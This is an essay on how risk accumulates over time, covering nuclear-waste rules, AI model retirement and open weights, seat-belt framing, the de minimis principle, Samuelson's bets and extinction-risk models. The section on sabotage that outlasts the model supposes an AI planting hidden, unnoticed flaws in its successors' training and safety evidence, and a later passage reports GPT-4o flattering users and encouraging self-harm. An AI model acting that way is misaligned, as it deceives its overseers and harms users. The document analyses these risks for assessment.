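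Commenters also objected to using the median. If 90% of simulations gave a dose of 10 millirem a year and the other 10% gave 5,000, the median would be 10 and the mean 509. A limit on the median can therefore miss an unlikely but very large release, even when the period is long enough to include it.

Lengthening the period also raised the chance that an event analysts were allowed to ignore would happen within it. The EPA let them ignore events with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year, which amounts to one in 10,000 over the original 10,000 years but 1% over a million years. The 2005 proposal would also have let them leave out processes that made little difference in the first 10,000 years. The EPA made an exception for general corrosion of the containers, which is certain to happen and matters much more later on.

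### Sabotage that outlasts the model

An AI model can do lasting damage even if it is in service only briefly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) collects the release and retirement dates of widely used models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for December 2026, also about 16 months later. Software that such a model wrote, or training data that it prepared, may stay in use much longer.

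Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, the company considers this threshold most relevant to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. That model might be retired long before the catastrophe happens.

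The policy defines the harm as a rise in the odds of a catastrophe, so the harm occurs when the sabotage does, and an assessor can count it before any catastrophe happens. Suppose that during 16 months of service a model has a 1% chance of planting a hidden flaw in its successors, and that the flaw would raise the chance of a catastrophe over the following ten years from 2% to 6%. The model adds nothing to the risk of a catastrophe during its own service, but it adds 0.04 percentage points to the ten-year risk. An assessor can include the 1% chance of serious sabotage in a short-term assessment without a precise ten-year forecast, but still has to judge whether the flaw would matter later.

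Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, presumably because a developer who finds a hidden flaw can usually remove it. The most serious cases are therefore the least likely to appear in incident records.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least stop it from acting. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model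 with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Under the framework, developers suspend the release of a model whose risk is unacceptable. If they discover the risk only after publishing the weights, they have to rely on responses from the wider world. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important. With GLM-5.3, for example, vetted security partners tested the model first, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations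 were complete.

A model can stay in use indefinitely and still pose a limited total risk if the hazard falls fast enough. The earlier example about weapons assumed a hazard of 0.01 attacks a year. At that rate, the chance of an attack is 1.3% for a hosted model that its developer withdraws after 16 months. For published weights, it is 9.5% over ten years if the hazard stays the same, and it approaches certainty over a long enough time. But if the hazard halved every year as people moved to other models, the chance over all future time would be only 1.4%.

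The evidence on how long people keep using open models is mixed. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran daily internet scans for a year to find publicly reachable servers using Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. The median model name appeared on only 18 of the 362 days with data, but the standard versions of Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) compares models' use in 2025 with their peak. By that measure, the ten most durable models from before 2022 were all base models, the general versions that developers adapt for particular tasks. Declining use is less reassuring when the danger is deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy.

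Users can also be slow to install fixes. Xu and colleagues followed five security fixes for Ollama. Of the internet addresses running a version older than a given fix, between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of outdated versions often fell, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones started with newer software. These figures could be too pessimistic for open models in general, because the flaws were in the software that runs the models and people who leave a server open to the internet may be unusually careless. Even so, a developer who relies on users to install a fix should check whether they do.

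### Stopping, noticing and repairing

After a system is stopped, the effects of its actions continue until someone repairs the damage. If an operator detects and repairs every failure, the expected harm per year is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time to repair and the damage per day. Limiting the failure rate may then be enough, as long as repairs stay quick. If the first failure cannot be repaired, the relevant measure is the cumulative probability of failure.

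Many failures can be repaired only for a limited time. Suppose an agent that manages a company's records starts to corrupt them at random, about once every 100 days. The company keeps backups for 30 days, so staff can restore the records if they notice the problem within that time. After that, the last clean copy is gone.

If a daily check has a 10% chance of finding the corruption, the chance that it goes unnoticed for 30 days is

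0.9³⁰ = 4.2%

On average, 3.65 such faults begin each year. The chance that at least one of them becomes permanent is therefore

1 − exp(−3.65 × 0.042) = 14%

| Daily chance of detection | Backups kept for | Faults per year | Permanent loss from one year's faults | Permanent loss from ten years' faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 days | 3.65 | 14% | 79% |
| 20% | 30 days | 3.65 | 0.45% | 4.4% |
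| 10% | 60 days | 3.65 | 0.65% | 6.3% |

All three rows have the same fault rate, so an assessor who judged only by that rate would see no difference between them. Doubling the chance of detection makes permanent loss over ten years about 18 times less likely, and doubling the life of the backups helps almost as much. Even with the better safeguards, the risk of permanent loss accumulates each year, so an estimate of it still needs a stated time horizon.

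### The case for leaving distant effects out

An estimate of harm far in the future may be little more than a guess. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice the EPA cites, suggests that decision-makers could give less weight to doses in the distant future because the estimates become so uncertain, which is different from caring less about future people. Forecasting is harder for AI assessors than for geologists, who can model the rock at Yucca Mountain over a million years because it changes slowly. Nobody can say with much confidence which AI systems will exist in ten years. A speculative figure for the 2040s could easily outweigh better evidence about next year.

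Later safeguards may also deal with the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that a model's acceptable level of capability depends partly on how well society can withstand and recover from misuse. Open weights can help because defenders can adapt the models and run them on their own machines. They add that this reduces overall risk only if defences improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them.

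The 2001 Yucca Mountain rule required the Department of Energy to assume that human knowledge and technology would stay the same, so the Department could not count on better cancer treatment to make a future leak more acceptable. That assumption would be too pessimistic for AI, where defences can change within months. But a developer who assumes that someone will fix a problem later should estimate how likely that is.

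Suppose a hidden flaw has a 2% hazard per year of causing a disaster, and a 20% hazard per year of someone finding and removing it first. The chance that it ever causes a disaster is

0.02/(0.02 + 0.20) = 9%

If the hazard of removal is only 2% a year, the chance of disaster rises to 50%. An assessor who cannot tell which hazard of removal is right could report a range of 9% to 50%. An assessment that covered only one year would miss the difference, because the first-year risk is about 2% either way.

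## Whether many small risks may be accepted one at a time

A one-in-ten-billion chance of disaster seems acceptable for one useful task. The agent in the running example does a million such tasks a day. If the same reasoning justifies each task, it seems to justify all of them, and therefore a 31% chance of disaster over ten years. Intuition is a poor guide here, because people's reactions to a risk can depend on the time period used to describe it.

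### Seat belts and floods

Most American drivers in the 1970s knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. It estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33%.

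They tested both versions on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon newspaper. Of those who saw the figures for a single trip, 10% expected to change how often they wore a belt, and 54% favoured a law requiring belts or air bags. Of those who saw the figures for 40,000 trips, 39% expected to wear a belt more often, and 78% favoured the law.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of persuasion, because the single-trip group also read that belts were unnecessary, while the other group read that they were important. The samples were also small, so the true gap in support for the law could plausibly be between 4 and 44 percentage points. Slovic and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour, and doubted that the effect would last, because every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver for not wearing one.

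An earlier experiment of theirs shows how readily people ignore small probabilities. Players of a farm management game could insure against several hazards, each with an expected loss of about $500 and a premium of $500. When the chance of a loss was 25%, 73% of players bought insurance. When it was 0.2%, only 33% did, although that loss would have meant losing the farm.

Later work on floods gives mixed results. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found in two studies that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over 30 years than in one stated over a single year. But *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand* (Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, 2021) found in an online experiment that stating the risk over a longer period had no significant average effect on demand for insurance, even with visual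 aids. The longer period generally raised demand among younger homeowners and lowered it among older ones, but this split needs confirmation because subgroup comparisons often turn up differences by chance. The two papers are compatible, since a person can find a flood more alarming and still not buy insurance.

### Whether the longer period corrects a mistake

The case for the longer period is that people are bad at adding up small risks. Some severely underestimate how a yearly flood risk accumulates, and others moderately overestimate it. Wearing a seat belt is also more a habit than a series of separate decisions, so it makes sense to compare it with the risk over a lifetime of driving.

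But a longer period multiplies the burden of a precaution as well as the risk. Suppose a belt takes five seconds to fasten and halves the chance of death. On one trip, the driver spends five seconds to avoid a one in seven million chance of dying. Over 40,000 trips, the driver spends 56 hours to avoid a chance of about 0.6%. Both come to about 1.1 years of fastening belts for each death avoided. Someone who correctly weighs the time against the risk will wear the belt whichever period they consider.

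A longer period misleads when it changes only one side of the comparison. Slovic and colleagues told the second group that the effort of wearing a seat belt was likely to be rewarded. By their own figures, two thirds of drivers would go 50 years without a disabling injury, so the effort was worthwhile but would probably not be rewarded. Similarly, a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding over 30 years, but an owner who plans to sell in five years faces only a 4.9% chance. If the insurer quotes a one-year premium next to a 30-year risk, the policy will look like a much better bargain than it is.

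Likewise, most readers will probably treat the agent's risk as zero if a developer gives it as one in ten billion per task, but they will probably be alarmed if a critic gives it as 31% over ten years. Both figures are correct, but readers also need to know what the agent would achieve over those ten years.

### Risks too small to count

Ignoring some risks is reasonable because, as Slovic and colleagues point out, people have limited time and attention. A person who worried about every lift that might fall and every dam that might burst could do little else. Risk managers have made this into a rule called the de minimis principle, which allows a decision-maker to ignore any risk below a threshold. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The philosopher Martin Smith, for example, would ignore the risk of a fatal car accident in an everyday decision.

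The rule's result depends on how the assessor divides the risk. An assessor who looked at the agent ten minutes at a time would find a risk of about 0.7 in a million in each period. If the threshold were one in a million, the assessor could ignore every period for ten years, and so ignore a 31% chance of disaster.

Accepting small risks one at a time can mean ignoring a certain death. Suppose a poison is sure to kill someone within 24 hours, and every moment is equally likely. A day has 8.64 million hundredths of a second, so the chance of death in any one of them is below one in a million. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that the principle of ignoring risks below some probability threshold either tells people to ignore risks as serious as a sure death or is impossible for ordinary people to use. The first problem arises if they apply the threshold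 to each risk separately. If they add up all the risks first, they need to know far more about the possible outcomes than most people do, and they use the time and attention that the principle was supposed to save.

This second problem is less serious for an AI developer than for a driver. A company that records every task can easily multiply a known failure rate by the number of tasks. The total would leave out failures that nobody has thought of, but comparing each risk with a threshold separately would miss them too.

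Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, so how conditions are divided could matter in practice. A condition with a rate of three in a billion would fail. If an engineer could redefine it as four narrower conditions with equal rates, each would pass, although the aircraft would be as dangerous as before. A regulator therefore needs rules for what counts as one condition.

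Defenders of the de minimis principle have tried other ways to decide which risks are negligible. The risk researchers Aven and Seif consider the principle useful for handling risk in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to them and discuss a threshold that depends on knowledge as well as probability. Such a threshold would stop people from ignoring a risk merely because a poorly supported estimate was low. But it would not stop them from dividing a risk into smaller ones, since someone could know the agent's rate per task perfectly and still add up the risk over only ten minutes.

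Smith instead proposes ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes, roughly those that would need a special explanation if they happened. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket is unlikely to win, but a win by any of them would be normal. Likewise, dividing the poisoned person's day into hundredths of a second would not make death negligible, because death at any of those moments would be normal. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson and suggests possible changes to the theory.

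How abnormal a disaster would be, in the sense of needing a special explanation, seems a poor guide to the total risk of a long deployment. If a disaster would need a special explanation on any single task, it would still need one if it occurred on any of 3.65 billion tasks. An assessor could therefore keep treating it as negligible however many tasks the agent did.

A simpler solution is to assess risk over the whole period that a decision covers. A developer decides whether to release an agent, not whether to allow each ten minutes of its work, so the risk threshold should apply to the whole deployment. This prevents the worst abuses of dividing risk into small parts, although a long series of releases can still add up to a large risk.

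### Samuelson's hundred bets

Gamblers are sometimes tempted to do the opposite and refuse one bet but accept many. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that this reasoning was a fallacy.

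The colleague reasoned that he was virtually certain to come out ahead. A hundred bets would win him $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer of them, which has a probability of 0.04%. Samuelson replied that the chance of a gain is not enough to decide whether to take the bets, because the unlikely losses could be as large as $10,000. Someone who maximises expected utility has to weight how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability.

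Preferring whichever option will probably turn out better can even produce circular preferences. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y better than Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z will probably turn out better than X, because X does better only when it brings its small gain and Z brings its small loss, which happens 26% of the time.

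Samuelson proved that a person who maximises expected utility must refuse any series of bets if they would refuse a single such bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happens in the first 99 of 100 bets, the person would rather not take the last one, so including it makes the series worse. Without it, the 99th bet is the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

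The assumption is stronger than it looks. Imagine that the colleague counts each dollar below his starting wealth as a loss of 3.5 dollars. To him, one bet is worth

(200 − 350)/2 = −75

and he refuses it. Two bets can leave him $400 ahead, $100 ahead in either of two ways, or $200 behind, so they are worth

(400 + 100 + 100 − 700)/4 = −25

and he refuses those too, as Samuelson's real colleague did. But a hundred bets are worth almost $5,000 to him, because he will hardly ever end below his starting wealth. The theorem does not apply to him, since after winning the first bet he would be glad to take another. It would leave him either $400 or $100 ahead.

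Samuelson's colleague may not have been making a mistake. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if the bettor would accept the single bet at higher levels of wealth. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is often consistent with maximising expected utility. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they grow richer.

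This defence of the colleague works only because later wins can make up for earlier losses. The table compares his bets with a series of independent risks, each with a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster.

| Number taken | Chance of losing money overall on the bets | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 17% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 63% |

Even good bets become dangerous if a loss can end the series. If the colleague has only $100 and must stop when it is gone, he has a 62% chance of going broke during the hundred bets. With $1,000, the chance is 0.8%. Samuelson mentions a person living at bare subsistence, for whom any loss would be almost infinitely bad. Such a person might refuse the series no matter how long it was.

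Samuelson also distinguished between adding risks and dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles its largest possible loss, but each owner becomes safer when more owners share the same ships. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2, which would have kept his largest possible loss at $100. Dividing a risk helps when the loss is money, because many people can each bear a small part of it. If ten companies each ran a tenth of the agent's tasks, each company would be responsible for less of the risk, but the chance of a disaster would be the same for everyone else.

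### The moral proxy problem

Software often makes risky choices that individual people used to make. A driver may face a certain kind of emergency once in a lifetime, whereas the designer of a self-driving car decides in advance how thousands of cars will respond to it. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whom such a system acts for, and calls this the moral proxy problem. If it acts for the user, the designer should consider the choices one at a time, but if it acts for the designer or a regulator, they should consider all the choices together.

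In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more lives on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

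Suppose a designer has to set one rule for a hundred such choices with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with only a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. This chance is the same as for Samuelson's bets because the choices have the same structure. Each time, choosing the second accident instead of the first saves two more people or one fewer, with equal probability. Thoma concludes that always choosing the first accident would be unreasonably cautious.

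Her other example is a car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200 and have only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

The number of choices needed before the total becomes predictable depends on how much better the riskier option is on average. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue in which going to the second accident has only a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 lives. Over a hundred choices, always going to the second accident would still have a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always going to the first. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 choices.

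Thoma sees problems with both approaches. A designer who follows users' caution will almost certainly cause more deaths overall, but one who ignores it makes choices that individual users might reasonably reject, and those users may feel responsible for the result. Letting users choose their own settings would respect their reasonable disagreements about risk. But the designer faces all the choices at once, and which users' cars end up in an emergency is partly luck. Thoma argues that designers have to choose one point of view because the two can require different software, but doesn't settle the problem.

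One might reply that the right choice shouldn't depend on who makes it. The victims' interests give this view some support. In the rescue example, a person with an equal chance of being any of the four victims would have a 25% chance of survival if the team went to the first accident and 37.5% if it went to the second. That person would want the team to go to the second, even if the choice arose only once. But victims in a real emergency already know where they are, and the one at the first accident would lose a certain rescue if the team went to the second.

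Samuelson's objection applies to the designer too, since being virtually certain to do better is not enough if the unlikely outcome is terrible. The objection matters little in the rescue example, because the worst result, a hundred failed rescues, is extremely improbable. It matters more if one error could affect every choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software has misjudged the second type of accident and nobody in those accidents can be saved. Always choosing the second accident would still save 135 people on average over a hundred choices, but it would have a 10% chance of saving nobody, and a designer could reasonably refuse that gamble.

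In Thoma's examples, looking at all the choices together favours the option that seems riskier in a single case. When the risk is an irreversible disaster, it can instead favour caution. A customer who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster that year, and could reasonably ignore it. The developer serves 365,000 such customers, so it faces a 3.6% chance of at least one disaster that year.

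A risk-neutral developer would not need a limit on total risk. If a disaster cost $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $100 per task, and any number of tasks would be worth doing if each was worth more than that. A limit of 1% over a stated period therefore reflects caution about the total risk. It makes most sense when the loss is so large or permanent that no number of successful tasks could make up for it.

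Letting customers choose their own limits would not provide that caution. If each of the 365,000 customers accepted at most a one in a million chance per year that their own tasks would cause a disaster, the combined chance could still reach 31% a year.

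## Extinction risk per century and over the long future

Human extinction is the clearest case of a loss that no later success could make up for. It also has no obvious time horizon. Researchers often state the risk per century, but many care about it because humanity could otherwise survive for millions of years.

The distinction between state and step hazards in Gan's model comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risks grow with the time humanity spends in a condition, while step risks come from going through a change. An asteroid strike is a state risk, because it becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids. Building the first AI that far outperforms people is mostly a step risk.

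Moving faster shortens the exposure to a state risk, but it can raise a transition risk by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a state risk of 0.1% a year, plus a transition risk of 9% if the stage lasts 10 years, 3% if it lasts 30 and 1% if it lasts 90. The total risk is about 6% for the 30-year stage and about 10% for either of the others.

Delay helps more if people use the time well. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. By the time it resumes development, its computing power has grown, so it can repeat its original development path with a smaller share of the total. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The loss to customers from the delay also depends on the time horizon. They lose all the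 value of the developer's services over two years but only 13% over five.

### Thorstad's argument from cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often neglect cumulative risk. Suppose the risk is r in every century. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

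If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and its chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in five billion. If the risk stays at 1% per century, humanity can expect to survive 99 more centuries.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risk unchanged. The expected number of centuries rises to (1 − r + fr)/r, so the gain is

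(1 − r + fr)/r − (1 − r)/r = f

Eliminating this century's risk therefore adds one expected century, whether r is 20% or 0.1%. Cutting the risk by a tenth adds ten expected years. These benefits are large, but tiny compared with the millions of centuries often cited in arguments for preventing extinction.

Thorstad applied similar reasoning to a well-known claim of Bostrom's. As the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If the reduction refers to risk over the next billion years, humanity's chance of surviving that long must end up at least one in 100 million. If the risk is constant, it must then be less than about two in a million per century.

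A critic replied in an online exchange that extinction risk need not stay constant over time. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and a 0.01% chance of then lasting a billion, raising the first figure to 1.01% adds one in 100 million to the overall chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad answered that people still have to argue for such probabilities, not just put them into a model.

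### A temporary time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later be much lower. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The expected future is then 8,000 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk raises it to 10,000. That is a gain of 2,000 centuries, compared with one century if the risk stayed at 20%.

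A small chance of such a fall is enough to change the result. The table assumes that risk otherwise stays at 20% for ever.

| Chance that later risk falls to 0.01% per century | Expected centuries gained by eliminating this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 201 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.02 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, because technology is the main source of the danger and is advancing quickly. One respondent thought he overstated how surprising such a fall would be. Humanity's long history suggests that extinction risk used to be low, so on this view the main surprise is that it is high now, and a return to a low level is not much more surprising than staying high forever. Another respondent pointed out that a steady upward trend, or a rare sudden jump, would also leave the risk high. The first respondent conceded that such general reasoning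 might support odds of up to about a thousand to one against a time of perils, but not far longer odds. According to the table, even a one in 1,000 chance of a time of perils triples the gain.

A rate per century can also poorly describe a single transition whose date is unknown. Suppose the only danger is one event that has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and that it could have happened in the past century but didn't. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a one in three chance that the event comes in the next century, so the risk of extinction in that century is 17%. Because the event can happen only once, humanity has a 51% chance of lasting 100 centuries. A constant risk of 17% per century would make that chance one in 80 million.

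However, some transitions leave a permanent state risk behind. A sceptic in the same exchange gave the example of nuclear weapons, which are still dangerous long after their invention. If future technologies left a risk of 1% per century, humanity could expect another 99 centuries, which is longer than recorded history but far short of a million centuries.

Doubt about the size of a constant risk does not help Thorstad's critics in the same way. It makes long survival more likely, as with the unknown monthly risk discussed earlier. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is always 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is always 0.01%, the expected future is about 1,000 centuries. But eliminating this century's risk adds only one century, because it adds one whether the risk is 20% or 0.01%. It would add more only if risk were lower in later centuries than in this one.

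### Economic growth and total risk

Economists have tried to explain why risk might fall. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, found that with moderate assumptions the risk first rises and then declines as the economy grows. A later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts with pure state risk. The hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and faster progress means less time at each level. The cumulative hazard over all time is

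∫ δ(A)/(speed of progress at A) dA

If this total is finite, doubling the speed throughout halves it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that.

The next version of the model includes a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. The model assumes 2% annual growth in technology, a 2% discount rate and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, the hazard rises for roughly 25 more years and then slowly declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

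In this model, stopping technological progress lowers the risk of catastrophe over the next century but raises it over all time. If technology stopped advancing and the hazard stayed at today's level, the risk over the next century would be about 10%, compared with about 13.5% if growth continued. Over all time, the risk with continued growth is 35%. If progress stopped, the cumulative risk would pass 35% after about four centuries and keep rising toward 100%.

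The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value too slowly, the planner never spends enough on safety and catastrophe is certain in the long run. The model also speeds up all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Accelerating AI alone could resemble this example more than the main model.

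In their model of transition risk, the hazard also depends on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ − 1), so it halves at ζ = 0, stays the same at ζ = 1 and doubles at ζ = 2. When ζ = 1, progress is like a series of dangerous experiments that each carry the same risk whenever they take place. Doing them sooner does not change the total risk, but never doing the later ones would avoid their risk.

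The 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against assuming that halting growth completely is safe, but the rate that minimizes risk could still be lower than today's.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

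In a simple model, how long a planner accepts a given annual extinction risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% extinction risk each year, and can be switched off at any time without losing the gains. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose this ratio is six today. If every 10% rise in consumption adds equally to people's welfare, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, by which time the cumulative risk is 33%. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, the ratio reaches ten after 4.5 years, and the cumulative risk is only 4.4%.

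Jones also found that people would tolerate far more total risk if AI reduced ordinary deaths. Bostrom's own paper concentrates on that possibility.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom considers the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy compared with never launching when

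(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the maximum acceptable risk would be 33.3%. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

Waiting may make the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. Let m₀ be the current death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. If safety research reduces the risk continuously at a rate k, average life expectancy is highest when the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

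(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If the risk falls by 10% of its current value each year, k is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

The same approach can include future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence with the state risk of extinction while humanity waits. If this state risk is 0.1% a year and nearly all the value lies in a long future after a successful launch, the threshold becomes 0.001/(0.001 + k), or 0.9%. The table starts from a 20% launch risk and again assumes it falls by 10% a year.

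| Whose future counts | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 48% | None |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 19% | 8 months |
| A person with 60 years left | 13% | 4 years |
| Humanity over a very long future | 0.9% | 29 years |

At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the 29-year delay. Someone who counts only existing people could reasonably find that delay appalling, and someone who counts every future generation could be just as appalled by an 18% or 19% chance of extinction.

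Bostrom had noticed this conflict long before. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, notes that caring only about existing people is a reason to develop technology faster, since advanced technology might save them.

His more detailed models often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving development into secret military programmes.

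### Discounting later lives

Discounting gives less weight to welfare because it comes later. With a 3% annual discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's launch-now-or-never comparison falls from 97% to 44%, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk is 50% and can never be reduced, launching immediately is best without discounting, but never launching is best with it. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk with the same discount rate rises to 72%, and launching immediately is best again.

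A 3% annual discount rate gives someone living a century from now about 5% of the weight of someone living today, and someone living 500 years from now less than a millionth. A planner who uses this rate will mostly ignore the long future, even without deciding to exclude future people.

One reason to discount future lives slightly is that future people may never exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, which would justify a discount rate of only about 0.0001%. Using a 3% rate for this reason would imply that humanity's yearly extinction risk is about 3%.

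### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom's strongest objection is that Bostrom's model excludes future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly, but Haggstrom says it lets him disown the reckless conclusions while still publishing them. Haggstrom also argues that the model mostly counts how long and how well people live, and ignores much of what they want. Many people care about future generations, and few would accept a large chance of everyone's death for a chance at a 1,000-year life. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

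The surgery comparison is weak on this point because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. Consent would also matter among existing people, since the answers in the table differ greatly between a person with ten years left to live and a person with 60.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to study the components separately. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that 97% is only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and he does not recommend accepting that risk.

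### Survey questions with and without a time limit

Surveys of AI researchers offer a rough test of whether experts adjust their estimates to the time horizon. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 researchers and gave different groups different versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another version added the words "within the next 100 years".

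| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
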